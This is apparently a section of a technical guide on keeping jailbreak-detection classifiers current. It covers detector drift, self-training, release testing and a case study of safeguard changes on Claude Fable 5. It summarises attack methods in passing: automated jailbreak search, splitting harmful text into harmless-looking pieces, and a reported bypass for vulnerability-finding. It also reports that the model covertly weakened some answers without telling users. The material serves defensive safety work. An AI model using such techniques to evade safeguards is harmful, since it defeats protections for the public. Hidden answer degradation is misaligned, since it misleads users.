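### How quickly a detector goes out of date

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public study of drift in jailbreaks. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are simulated traffic. To produce them, the researchers took 76 templates from a website where users voted on jailbreaks, then drew ten a day, favoring those with the most votes or the fastest-growing totals. Most of the other jailbreaks came from online forums and prompt-sharing sites. Nearly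 every template carries a different harmful request, so that a detector can't succeed by memorizing the requests.

A small Llama model was fine-tuned on the first month of data. Without further training, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

They then tried retraining the detector every week. In one setup, it learned from the true label of every prompt, which would be far too expensive in practice. In the other, called self-training, the detector labeled each week's prompts itself, and the researchers trained the next version on those labels as if they were correct.

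| | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, true labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, self-training | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter setting, self-training cut misses from 4.2% to 0.3% using no human labels after the first month. Piet and colleagues attribute this to slow drift. Suppose attacks move one step a week away from the original examples, and a detector recognizes any attack within three steps of its training data. An unchanged detector starts to miss attacks in the fourth week. A self-trained one labels the first week's attacks correctly, retrains on them, and can then recognize attacks a step further out. But if an attack jumps ten steps at once, the detector labels it harmless, and retraining reinforces the mistake.

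### Where self-training failed

Self-training needs enough true labels to start from. When the detector began with only one week of them, it couldn't reach a 0.1% false positive rate, so the table shows its recall at a 0.3% false positive rate. At that rate, a detector that was never retrained had a recall of 95.5%.

| Retraining interval | True labels | Self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 99.8% | 97.3% |
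| Monthly | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Every two months | 99.6% | 95.5% |

The benefit disappeared when self-training happened only every two months. After a full month of true labels, however, longer intervals did not remove the benefit. Monthly and weekly self-training then both caught 99.7% of jailbreaks in the last month of data at a 0.1% false positive rate.

Training only on the cases the detector was least sure about also failed. At a 1% false positive rate, recall was 97.8% with the most uncertain half of each week's data and 96.8% with the most uncertain tenth, compared with 98.0% without retraining. Uncertain cases are the ones a detector is most likely to mislabel. They can still be worth sending to human reviewers, who can correct the labels.

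The type of classifier mattered too. When Piet and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of a frozen language model, a design similar to the probes described earlier, self-training lowered recall from 96.4% to 95.6%, while training on true labels raised it to 99.9%. They ran each of these variations only once, so differences of about one percentage point may be noise.

Self-training did worst on attacks unlike any in the data. These came from AutoDAN and GCG, two programs that search for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Of the prompts that drew harmful replies, the self-trained detector caught 10% of those from AutoDAN and 14% of those from GCG.

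### Testing what a prompt does

Piet and colleagues built a monitor that finds such attacks by testing a prompt's effect on a model instead of its wording. It first checks whether the model's reply was harmful. If so, a language model separates the harmful request from the text around it, which may be a jailbreak. The monitor then combines that text with ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small model. If the replies cover at least five kinds of harm, the monitor classifies the text as a jailbreak.

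The detector caught 51% of the AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the GCG attacks that drew harmful replies. It caught 95.9% of the 2023 jailbreaks that worked, at a 1% false positive rate, and its performance didn't decline over time. It also caught three-quarters of the working jailbreaks that a separate self-trained detector missed.

The monitor can't replace a fast classifier because it acts only after the model has replied. It is also designed for universal jailbreaks, so it can miss a prompt that works for only one request. Running it would take a lot of computation. In the researchers' tests, the tool that checks for harmful replies had a false positive rate of 1.14%. In the running example, it would wrongly flag about 114,000 harmless exchanges a day, and testing each one ten times would take over a million extra replies from the small model. A 1% false positive rate for the whole process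 would still leave about 100,000 false alarms a day. Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor to show analysts possible new threats, not to label training data automatically.

### Attackers who don't adapt

All these results assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it. The study therefore covers changes in ordinary traffic and the spread of new jailbreaks, but not attackers who test prompts against the classifier and keep whatever works. It is much less safe to assume that drift is slow when attackers do this. The study also left out multi-turn attacks.

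The mix of prompts also helped self-training. About one in six was a jailbreak, so at a 0.1% false positive rate, the detector would label only about 20 harmless prompts as attacks in the whole dataset, compared with nearly 3,900 actual jailbreaks. In the running example, 93% of the exchanges that the classifier flags are harmless, so if the operator treated every flag as a correct label, most of the "attacks" in the next training set would be false alarms. The classifier would also label 180 of the 200 daily attacks from family B as harmless. Human review of the flags would correct the false alarms but would miss those 180 attacks, because the classifier never flagged them.

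Piet and colleagues also assume that a prompt's correct label never changes, but operators revise their rules. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. If a change like this alters what counts as harmful, people have to relabel the affected examples, because a self-trained classifier would keep labeling by the old rule.

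### How long a bypass stays open

Since some attacks will get through, the operator also needs to know how much of the time attackers have a working bypass. Suppose each one takes *n* days to notice and *r* days to repair, and the next appears *g* days after the repair. Then

share of time with an open bypass = (*n* + *r*)/(*n* + *r* + *g*).

If a bypass takes one day to notice and two more to repair, and the next appears 20 days after the repair, the classifier has an open bypass for 3 of every 23 days, or 13% of the time.

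| Change to the example | Share of time with an open bypass |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Repair takes one day instead of two | 9% |
| Noticing takes two weeks instead of one day | 44% |
| The next bypass appears after five days instead of 20 | 38% |

The formula covers a single series of bypasses. If three independent series each had an open bypass 13% of the time, at least one bypass would be open 34% of the time.

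In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on 10% to 20% of days, or less. The 13% in the example falls within that range. With a three-day response, the gap between a repair and the next public jailbreak must average at least 12 days to keep the figure at or below 20%. If noticing a jailbreak took one day and repairing it took ten, the upper end of Anthropic's estimate for quick fixes, the average gap would have to be at least 44 days.

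By February 2026, the public record looked better than that forecast. Anthropic wrote in its risk report that it knew of no publicly known universal jailbreak since it launched its upgraded classifiers in May 2025. But jailbreaks that bounty hunters and outside red-teamers found privately had taken longer to fix than the company had hoped. It said it was working to shorten repair times and would return to the subject in its next report.

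The lack of public jailbreaks is encouraging, but it doesn't show that bypasses were rarely available, because attackers may keep theirs secret. Anthropic's threat intelligence staff had found none in private spaces either, but the company acknowledged that they might not have gotten into the right ones.

On the contractor platforms that Constantin described, the biology classifiers were off for about 11 months, far longer than any repair time in the example, which shows how much it can matter to notice an outage quickly. Anthropic's 2025 report treats time when the classifiers are down and the model answers harmful queries as similar to, but worse than, an available universal jailbreak.

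### When to retrain

A fixed schedule adds waiting time to every repair. If bypasses appear at random, a weekly schedule adds an average of three and a half days, which raises the exposure in the example from 13% to 25%. A monthly schedule adds about 15 days and raises the exposure to 47%.

Piet and colleagues found no such difference between weekly and monthly retraining because the attacks they studied changed slowly and the detector started with a month of good labels. A regular schedule is therefore reasonable for gradual drift, but the operator should start work on a serious new bypass as soon as someone confirms it.

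Sangfor starts a round of retraining whenever its staff confirm a new threat. It ran 15 rounds from April to June 2026, or about one every four days, whereas its old manual process could handle at most three or four a month. Ming and colleagues kept the human check, rather than letting the system start rounds by itself, to make the process harder to poison.

Retraining on every new label also has drawbacks. One day of traffic in the running example supplies only 20 labeled attacks from family B, which may all come from the same few people. Each retrained classifier can introduce new errors, so the operator has to test it. The quick corrections described earlier can cover the first few days while reviewers collect a more varied set of examples.

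### Keeping old attacks in the data

Dropping a faded attack from the training data saves space, but the attack can return. Old jailbreaks take almost no effort to try again, and new users often find the popular ones first. Suppose the operator drops family A after attackers move to B, and recall on A falls from 95% to 50%. If the attackers then return to their original mix, the classifier will miss 400 attacks a day from A instead of 40.

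A classifier can also lose accuracy on familiar prompts when it trains only on new attacks. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the median F1 score on the original kind of prompt was 80% after full fine-tuning, compared with 85% after AdaptiveGuard's lighter update. Of the 954 test prompts, 640 were harmful, so a classifier that called every prompt harmful would have scored about 80%. Because the updates contained only jailbreaks, full fine-tuning may have taught the classifier to flag almost everything.

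Yang and colleagues also updated one classifier on ten attacks in a row and tested it on each attack right after the update for that attack. It caught every test example, which they took as evidence that it remembered the earlier attacks. But to measure forgetting, they would have had to test it on the first attack again after the tenth update.

Sangfor retrains on all its old data, which mostly keeps new versions from getting worse at detecting earlier threats. But its release rule still lets a new version score up to five F1 points below the previous one on any earlier threat. Six such losses in a row would add up to 30 points, so an operator with a similar rule should also compare each version's score on each threat with the best score of any earlier version.

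The training set grows if every example is kept. Sangfor started with about 200,000 examples and keeps 2,000 to 2,800 for each new threat. At 90 threats a year, the set would roughly double in the first year. That seems manageable for a small classifier, but Piet and colleagues warn that costs could become a problem over several years. Removing near-copies of old attacks would slow the growth while keeping examples of every attack method.

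### Whether repairs make attacks costlier

Repeatedly repairing a classifier could make it harder for attackers to find new attacks, or they could switch to others that are just as easy to find. In 2025, Anthropic expected repairs to make its system more robust over time, because training against one category of jailbreak can also help against new ones. In February 2026, it added that many known jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so a repair may also block some jailbreaks that nobody has discovered.

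Good results on known attacks don't show that a classifier will stop new ones. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks one technique in over 99% of cases. Blocking that technique mattered because it had prompted US export controls, but the figure doesn't measure how hard it is to find another. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a classifier continuously against a simulated attacker that develops new strategies. The classifier caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts on nine benchmarks, but these tests don't show how well it would hold up against people who studied it.

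People who study a system's defenses still get through them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers tailored attacks to the company's defenses, for example by splitting harmful text into innocent-looking pieces. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that his team's attacks succeeded against every frontier model it tested, though safeguards had made the attacks significantly harder.

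The US think tank CNAS (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. The institute also found one for single-turn conversations with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that a skilled red-teamer would need about 50 hours. These times aren't directly comparable, because the testers, tools and models all differed, but they give little support to the idea that repairs have made attacks steadily harder.

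Fixing bypasses quickly can make an attacker do more work, even if each new bypass is as easy to find as the last. Suppose a weapons project needs 30 days of access, and each bypass works for three days. The attacker needs ten bypasses, which would take 500 hours to find at 50 hours each, but only 60 hours at six hours each. Quick fixes protect less if the operator takes longer to notice a bypass, or if the attacker can get all the necessary answers in one session.

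Stricter safeguards can also block harmless requests from legitimate users. CNAS notes that Anthropic made Fable 5's safeguards cautious at launch, knowing that this would sometimes happen. An operator that counted only blocked attacks could mistake a classifier that blocks more requests of every kind for one that is better at telling attacks from harmless requests.

To find out whether repairs are making attacks harder, the operator could give equally skilled red-teamers the same tools and time to attack the old and new classifiers, with both set to the same false positive rate. If finding a new universal jailbreak takes 50 hours on the old version and 80 on the new one, the repair has made attacks harder. If it takes 50 hours on both, the repair has only made attackers change their method.

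## How to test a new classifier before release

The easiest way to compare a retrained classifier with the current one is to run both on exchanges that reviewers have already labeled. But if the current classifier flagged all of those exchanges, the retrained one can at best catch the same number of attacks.

Suppose a candidate in the running example would catch 740 of the 780 attacks that the current classifier flags each day, plus 110 of the 220 that it misses. The candidate would then catch 850 attacks a day, 70 more than the current classifier. But on a test set of attacks that the current classifier flagged, the current classifier scores 100% and the candidate only 95%.

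This test set favors the candidate on false alarms, because every harmless exchange in it is one that the current classifier wrongly flagged. If the candidate clears 4,000 of these 9,999 exchanges, it appears to cut false alarms by 40%. But it might also flag 6,000 harmless exchanges that the current classifier lets through. Those exchanges aren't in the test set, and they would raise the total number of false alarms to 11,999.

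Desai's *Human-in-the-loop ML systems for platform integrity* describes the same problem on platforms where people review only the uncertain cases. Using the system's automatic decisions as labels for the other cases doesn't solve it, because those labels are noisy. Desai recommends testing on fresh samples of real traffic.

### Building a frozen test set

A fairer test set includes attacks that the current classifier missed. The operator can collect them from audits, bounty programs, red-teamers and offline monitors. The operator also has to keep the test examples, and any near-copies or synthetic variants of them, out of training. Cunningham and colleagues split their data by person, so their test set of about 7,000 exchanges came only from red-teamers whose work they had never used for training.

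They also set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations before comparing how many attacks got through. Otherwise, a classifier could have blocked more attacks just by flagging more conversations overall.

A frozen test set becomes less reliable if engineers use it to make choices. Suppose they train 20 candidates that all have a true recall of 80% and test them on 400 attacks. If the candidates' errors are unrelated, the best one will typically score nearly 84% by luck. Engineers should therefore choose among candidates on a separate set and use the frozen set only to test the finalist. Cunningham and colleagues broke this rule in one experiment when they combined pairs of classifiers using whichever weights worked best on the test set. For their best pair, equal weights did almost as well, so the effect was probably small.

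The frozen set also needs harmless exchanges, but it can't easily hold enough of them to measure the false positive rate precisely. At a rate of 0.1%, 1,000 harmless examples produce one false alarm on average, too few to show whether the rate has doubled. Even 100,000 would produce about 100, with a margin of error of 20%. It makes more sense to fill the harmless part of the set with requests that resemble attacks and to measure the overall false positive rate on live traffic.

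Unlike a fixed list of attacks, red-teamers can adapt to a classifier, but they find few serious weaknesses. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, they made 198,000 attempts and found one. At the previous system's rate, they would have found three or four on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The new system is probably stronger, but this count alone doesn't prove it.

### A gate that blocks any loss

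Some operators automate the decision to release a new version. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes SIFT, a system that sorts business documents and can retrain and release its own classifier. The operator names critical categories, such as non-disclosure agreements. SIFT blocks a release if the candidate's F1 score in any of these categories is lower than the current version's, even if overall accuracy has improved. It also blocks any candidate that does worse on a frozen test set, either overall or in a critical category.

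To test the rule, Răduță and colleagues built a simpler version that sorted news articles into four topics, with business as the critical one. The first classifier's F1 score on business was 0.609. Two candidates trained on additional labels from language models scored about 0.69 and passed. For a third candidate, the researchers deliberately mislabeled 60% of the business articles in the training data. It scored 0.345, and the rule blocked it.

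That test shows that the gate can stop a disastrous release, but not how well it detects small losses. Răduță and colleagues also didn't test the gate as the mix of documents changed over time. They acknowledge that a frozen set can't reveal a loss on a kind of document it doesn't contain.

A safety classifier would need a different score, because F1 can stay the same while misses double. A classifier with 80% precision and 90% recall has an F1 score of 0.85, and so does one with 90% precision and 80% recall. SIFT's rule would let the second replace the first. A better test would set both classifiers to the same false positive rate and compare their recall in each category.

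Rejecting a candidate for any loss would also block many good ones. Suppose there are ten critical categories, and a candidate is exactly as good as the current classifier in all of them. By chance, it will score slightly lower in about half. If the categories are independent, its chance of passing all ten is only about one in 1,000. Sangfor's rule, by contrast, is too lenient, because its five-point allowance lets small losses add up.

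The operator can tell a real drop in detection from chance by looking at the attacks on which the two classifiers disagree. Suppose the test set has 400 attacks from family A. The current classifier alone catches 10 of them, and the candidate alone catches 6. Two equally good classifiers would produce a split at least this bad for the candidate 23% of the time, so this is weak grounds for blocking it. If the split were 30 to 10, the chance would be about 0.1%, and the operator should block the release or find out what the candidate has stopped catching.

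### Results by harm, language and harmless subject

An overall score can hide a serious drop in performance in one category. For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests into four groups and describes what its Fable 5 classifiers should do with each.

| Type of request | Example | What the classifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual-use | Developing exploits | Block |
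| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging | Allow |

A candidate classifier could block fewer ransomware requests and more debugging requests without changing the total number of blocks. Reporting results separately for each group would show both errors.

Dividing the results by language as well requires many more examples. Ten types of harm in ten languages make 100 combinations, so the operator needs 5,000 attacks to test 50 in each. Even then, a measured recall of 90% in any one combination would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Translating the same attacks into every language makes the results easier to compare, but it leaves out slang and methods that only native speakers would use.

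Testers also need to measure the false positive rate separately for each harmless subject, especially those close to a dangerous topic. In Anthropic's 2025 retraining test, the retrained classifier blocked additional harmless questions about advanced biology, which would barely have changed an overall false positive rate.

### A silent run on live traffic

In a silent run, the candidate scores live traffic while the current classifier still makes the decisions. Almost all traffic is harmless, so the share of it that the candidate flags is a good estimate of the false positive rate, even without labels. The operator can also check whether the candidate is fast enough and which subjects it flags most often.

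Anthropic tested its first generation of these classifiers on a much smaller sample of 5,000 random conversations, where they increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). That is about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be from 0.23 to 0.59 points. The month-long silent run of the later system covered far more traffic, including its day-to-day changes.

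A silent run can also show which classifier catches more attacks. Suppose the operator sets the current classifier and the candidate to flag 10,000 exchanges each, and 8,000 of these are flagged by both. Reviewers then label a random sample from each group.

| Flagged by | Exchanges | Precision | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8,000 | 9% | 720 |
| Current classifier only | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
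| Candidate only | 2,000 | 6% | 120 |

The current classifier catches 760 attacks and the candidate catches 840. The candidate catches 720 of the same 760 attacks, or 95%, and 120 new ones. Desai calls the 720 "relative recall" and the 120 "additive recall", although both are counts of attacks, not recall in the usual sense.

True recall also depends on how many attacks both classifiers miss. If they both miss none, recall is 86% for the current classifier and 95% for the candidate. If they both miss 5,000, recall falls to 13% and 14%. The candidate catches about 11% more attacks either way, so the comparison shows which classifier catches more, but not whether either catches enough. Estimating true recall requires auditing traffic that neither classifier flagged.

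The ranking of the two classifiers depends only on the exchanges that one flags and the other doesn't. If reviewers label 300 exchanges flagged only by the first classifier and 300 flagged only by the second, which takes two people a day, the estimated gain of 80 attacks has a 95% confidence interval from about 18 to 142. With 100 from each group, the interval would include zero.

The operator should also read the 40 attacks that the current classifier catches but the candidate misses. If they are scattered across many kinds of harm, the gain of 120 probably outweighs them. If they include every attack of one dangerous kind, the operator should fix the candidate before release or keep the current classifier running alongside it for that kind of attack.

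### Gradual release and rollback

Testing a classifier silently, without letting it block requests, doesn't show how users will react to it. Once it starts blocking, ordinary users rephrase and resend their requests, which can raise the number of flags, and attackers start looking for ways around it. The operator can limit the damage from unexpected problems by letting the new classifier make decisions for 1% of accounts at first, then 10%, then all of them.

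At 1% of traffic in the running example, the new classifier would raise about 100 false alarms a day and catch about eight attacks. The operator would notice within a day if the false positive rate doubled, but if recall fell by a quarter, the daily catch would drop only from eight to six, and it could take more than a week to distinguish that from chance. A gradual release therefore protects users from a surge in false alarms much better than it detects missed attacks. Running the old classifier silently on the same accounts helps detect them, because reviewers can check what it flags and the new classifier doesn't.

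The operator should assign each account to one classifier rather than choosing a classifier at random for each exchange. Otherwise, an attacker could resend the same prompt until it reached a classifier that missed it. People with several accounts could still try both classifiers, which is a good reason to keep the transition short.

The operator has to keep the old classifier and its threshold ready to load so that it can reverse a bad release quickly. Before the release, the operator should also decide what would trigger a rollback, such as twice as many blocks on any harmless subject. Otherwise, a team that has spent weeks on the new version may be tempted to explain away a bad first day.

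A rollback brings back every weakness that the new version had fixed. If the release was meant to stop a serious jailbreak, the operator may do better to keep the new classifier for the category the jailbreak affects and restore the old one elsewhere. A probe reads the activations of one particular language model, so an operator that replaces the model and the probe together can't roll back the probe alone.

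### The case of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic changed the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 several times in the summer of 2026. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The table shows what Anthropic disclosed about each version.

| Date | Change | Training data Anthropic described | Effect on harmless requests | Evidence about misses |
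|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch with broad blocking | Cyber: harmful exchanges, imitated jailbreaks and automated attacks | Fallbacks of all kinds in under 5% of sessions | Cyber: flagged 407 of 410 test runs |
| June 30 | New cyber classifier aimed at one bypass | None | More flags on routine coding, no figure | Blocked that bypass over 99% of the time |
| August 7 | Rewritten biology rules and a retrained classifier | Examples based on the new rules | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | No figure |
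| September 1 | Fable 5.1, with updated cyber safeguards | Cyber: same kinds as in June | Fewer cyber false positives than at launch | Cyber: top score on a test set |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 says the company deliberately chose broad blocking at launch, putting coverage ahead of precision so that it could release the model sooner. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8. It also said that the traffic it would now keep for 30 days would help it find false positives.

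Users objected quickly, though the loudest complaints were about secrecy. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model deliberately weakened its answers to some requests about building advanced AI without telling users. Anthropic apologized and made this safeguard visible, but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had recently joined the company, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Visible blocks also help with testing, because users can't report a false alarm they don't know about.

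Results in outside tests varied widely by subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, while Vals AI, another testing company, saw refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* covers 120 harmless exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifiers blocked 43 of them, or 36%, but this average depends on the choice of subjects. They blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, 11 of 15 in virology, and none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics.

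The classifiers also blocked none of the 15 computer security questions, which seems to contradict the Vals AI result. But the exam questions tested knowledge, and the classifiers may react mainly to practical requests, such as writing an exploit. With only 15 questions, the true block rate could also be as high as 18%.

The June 30 release followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that the bypass reached only the "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. The new classifier blocked the reported technique but flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic didn't publish how much more often, so outsiders can't judge whether the fix was worth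 the extra false positives.

For the August update, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules that tell the classifier which biology content to block. It consulted experts, built new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) doesn't say whether that data included flagged user conversations. Given Anthropic's stated reason for keeping traffic, those conversations may have helped it decide which harmless uses to allow, but it hasn't confirmed this.

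Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it didn't publish a miss rate. Readers can't infer one from the 85% drop in fallbacks. Suppose 1,000 fallbacks before the update included 900 harmless requests and 100 that the rules were meant to block. The table shows two ways to get the same drop.

| | Harmless requests blocked | Intended blocks | Total fallbacks |
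|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| After, with no new misses | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| After, with many new misses | 110 | 40 | 150 |

Nothing suggests that the second outcome happened, but the fallback count alone isn't enough to rule it out. Some of the drop came from narrower rules rather than better detection. To separate the two effects, Anthropic could run both classifiers on the same examples, labeled under the new rules. A frozen test set with the old labels would be misleading because it would count some newly allowed requests as misses.

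Anthropic has published more about cyber misuse. The 407 flagged test runs at launch came from tasks in which a model tried to exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but these tests didn't include attempts to evade the classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the new classifiers "fully saturate" the company's test of harmful requests. That is a good result, but a test on which a classifier already gets the top score can't show whether a later version is better.

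The same document separates several kinds of harmless and harmful work, as this section recommends. Fable 5.1 blocks less defensive coding than Fable 5 did. It also blocks fewer searches for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly help defenders, but still blocks searches in compiled programs. However, the traffic for the vulnerability tests came from Anthropic's monitoring probes, and a language model labeled it. Requests that the probes did not detect would be missing from the tests.

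Anthropic mentions neither a silent run nor a gradual release in its announcements of the June 30 and August 7 classifiers, though it may have used both.

### Warning signs and how to check them

Most warning signs, before or after a release, have more than one possible cause. The operator can often tell the causes apart with one more measurement.

| Warning sign | Possible causes | Check that tells them apart |
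|---|---|---|
| Confirmed attacks fall | Fewer attacks, a new attack method, or reviewers missing more | Audit unflagged traffic and have experts relabel a sample of recent flags |
| One platform produces no flags | Very little traffic, or a classifier that isn't running | Compare the number of exchanges handled with the number scored |
| False alarms jump after a release | A change in traffic, a badly set threshold, or a worse classifier | Run both versions on the same recent traffic, then compare recall at equal false positive rates |
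| Blocks rise on one harmless subject | Too few harmless examples, a misread policy, or poisoning | Check the labels and source accounts of the training examples on that subject |
| Frozen-set scores stay high while bounty hunters succeed | A new attack method, or test examples that leaked into training | Search the training data for near-copies and test on recent attacks |
| A candidate catches fewer known attacks | A worse candidate, or a test set built from the old classifier's flags | Label samples of the flags that only one classifier raised |
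| Reviewers agree more often | Clearer instructions, or a mistake they share | Compare their labels with expert labels in each category |
| Blocks fall sharply after an update | Fewer false alarms, more misses, or narrower rules | Run both versions on the same harmful and harmless examples, labeled under the new rules |
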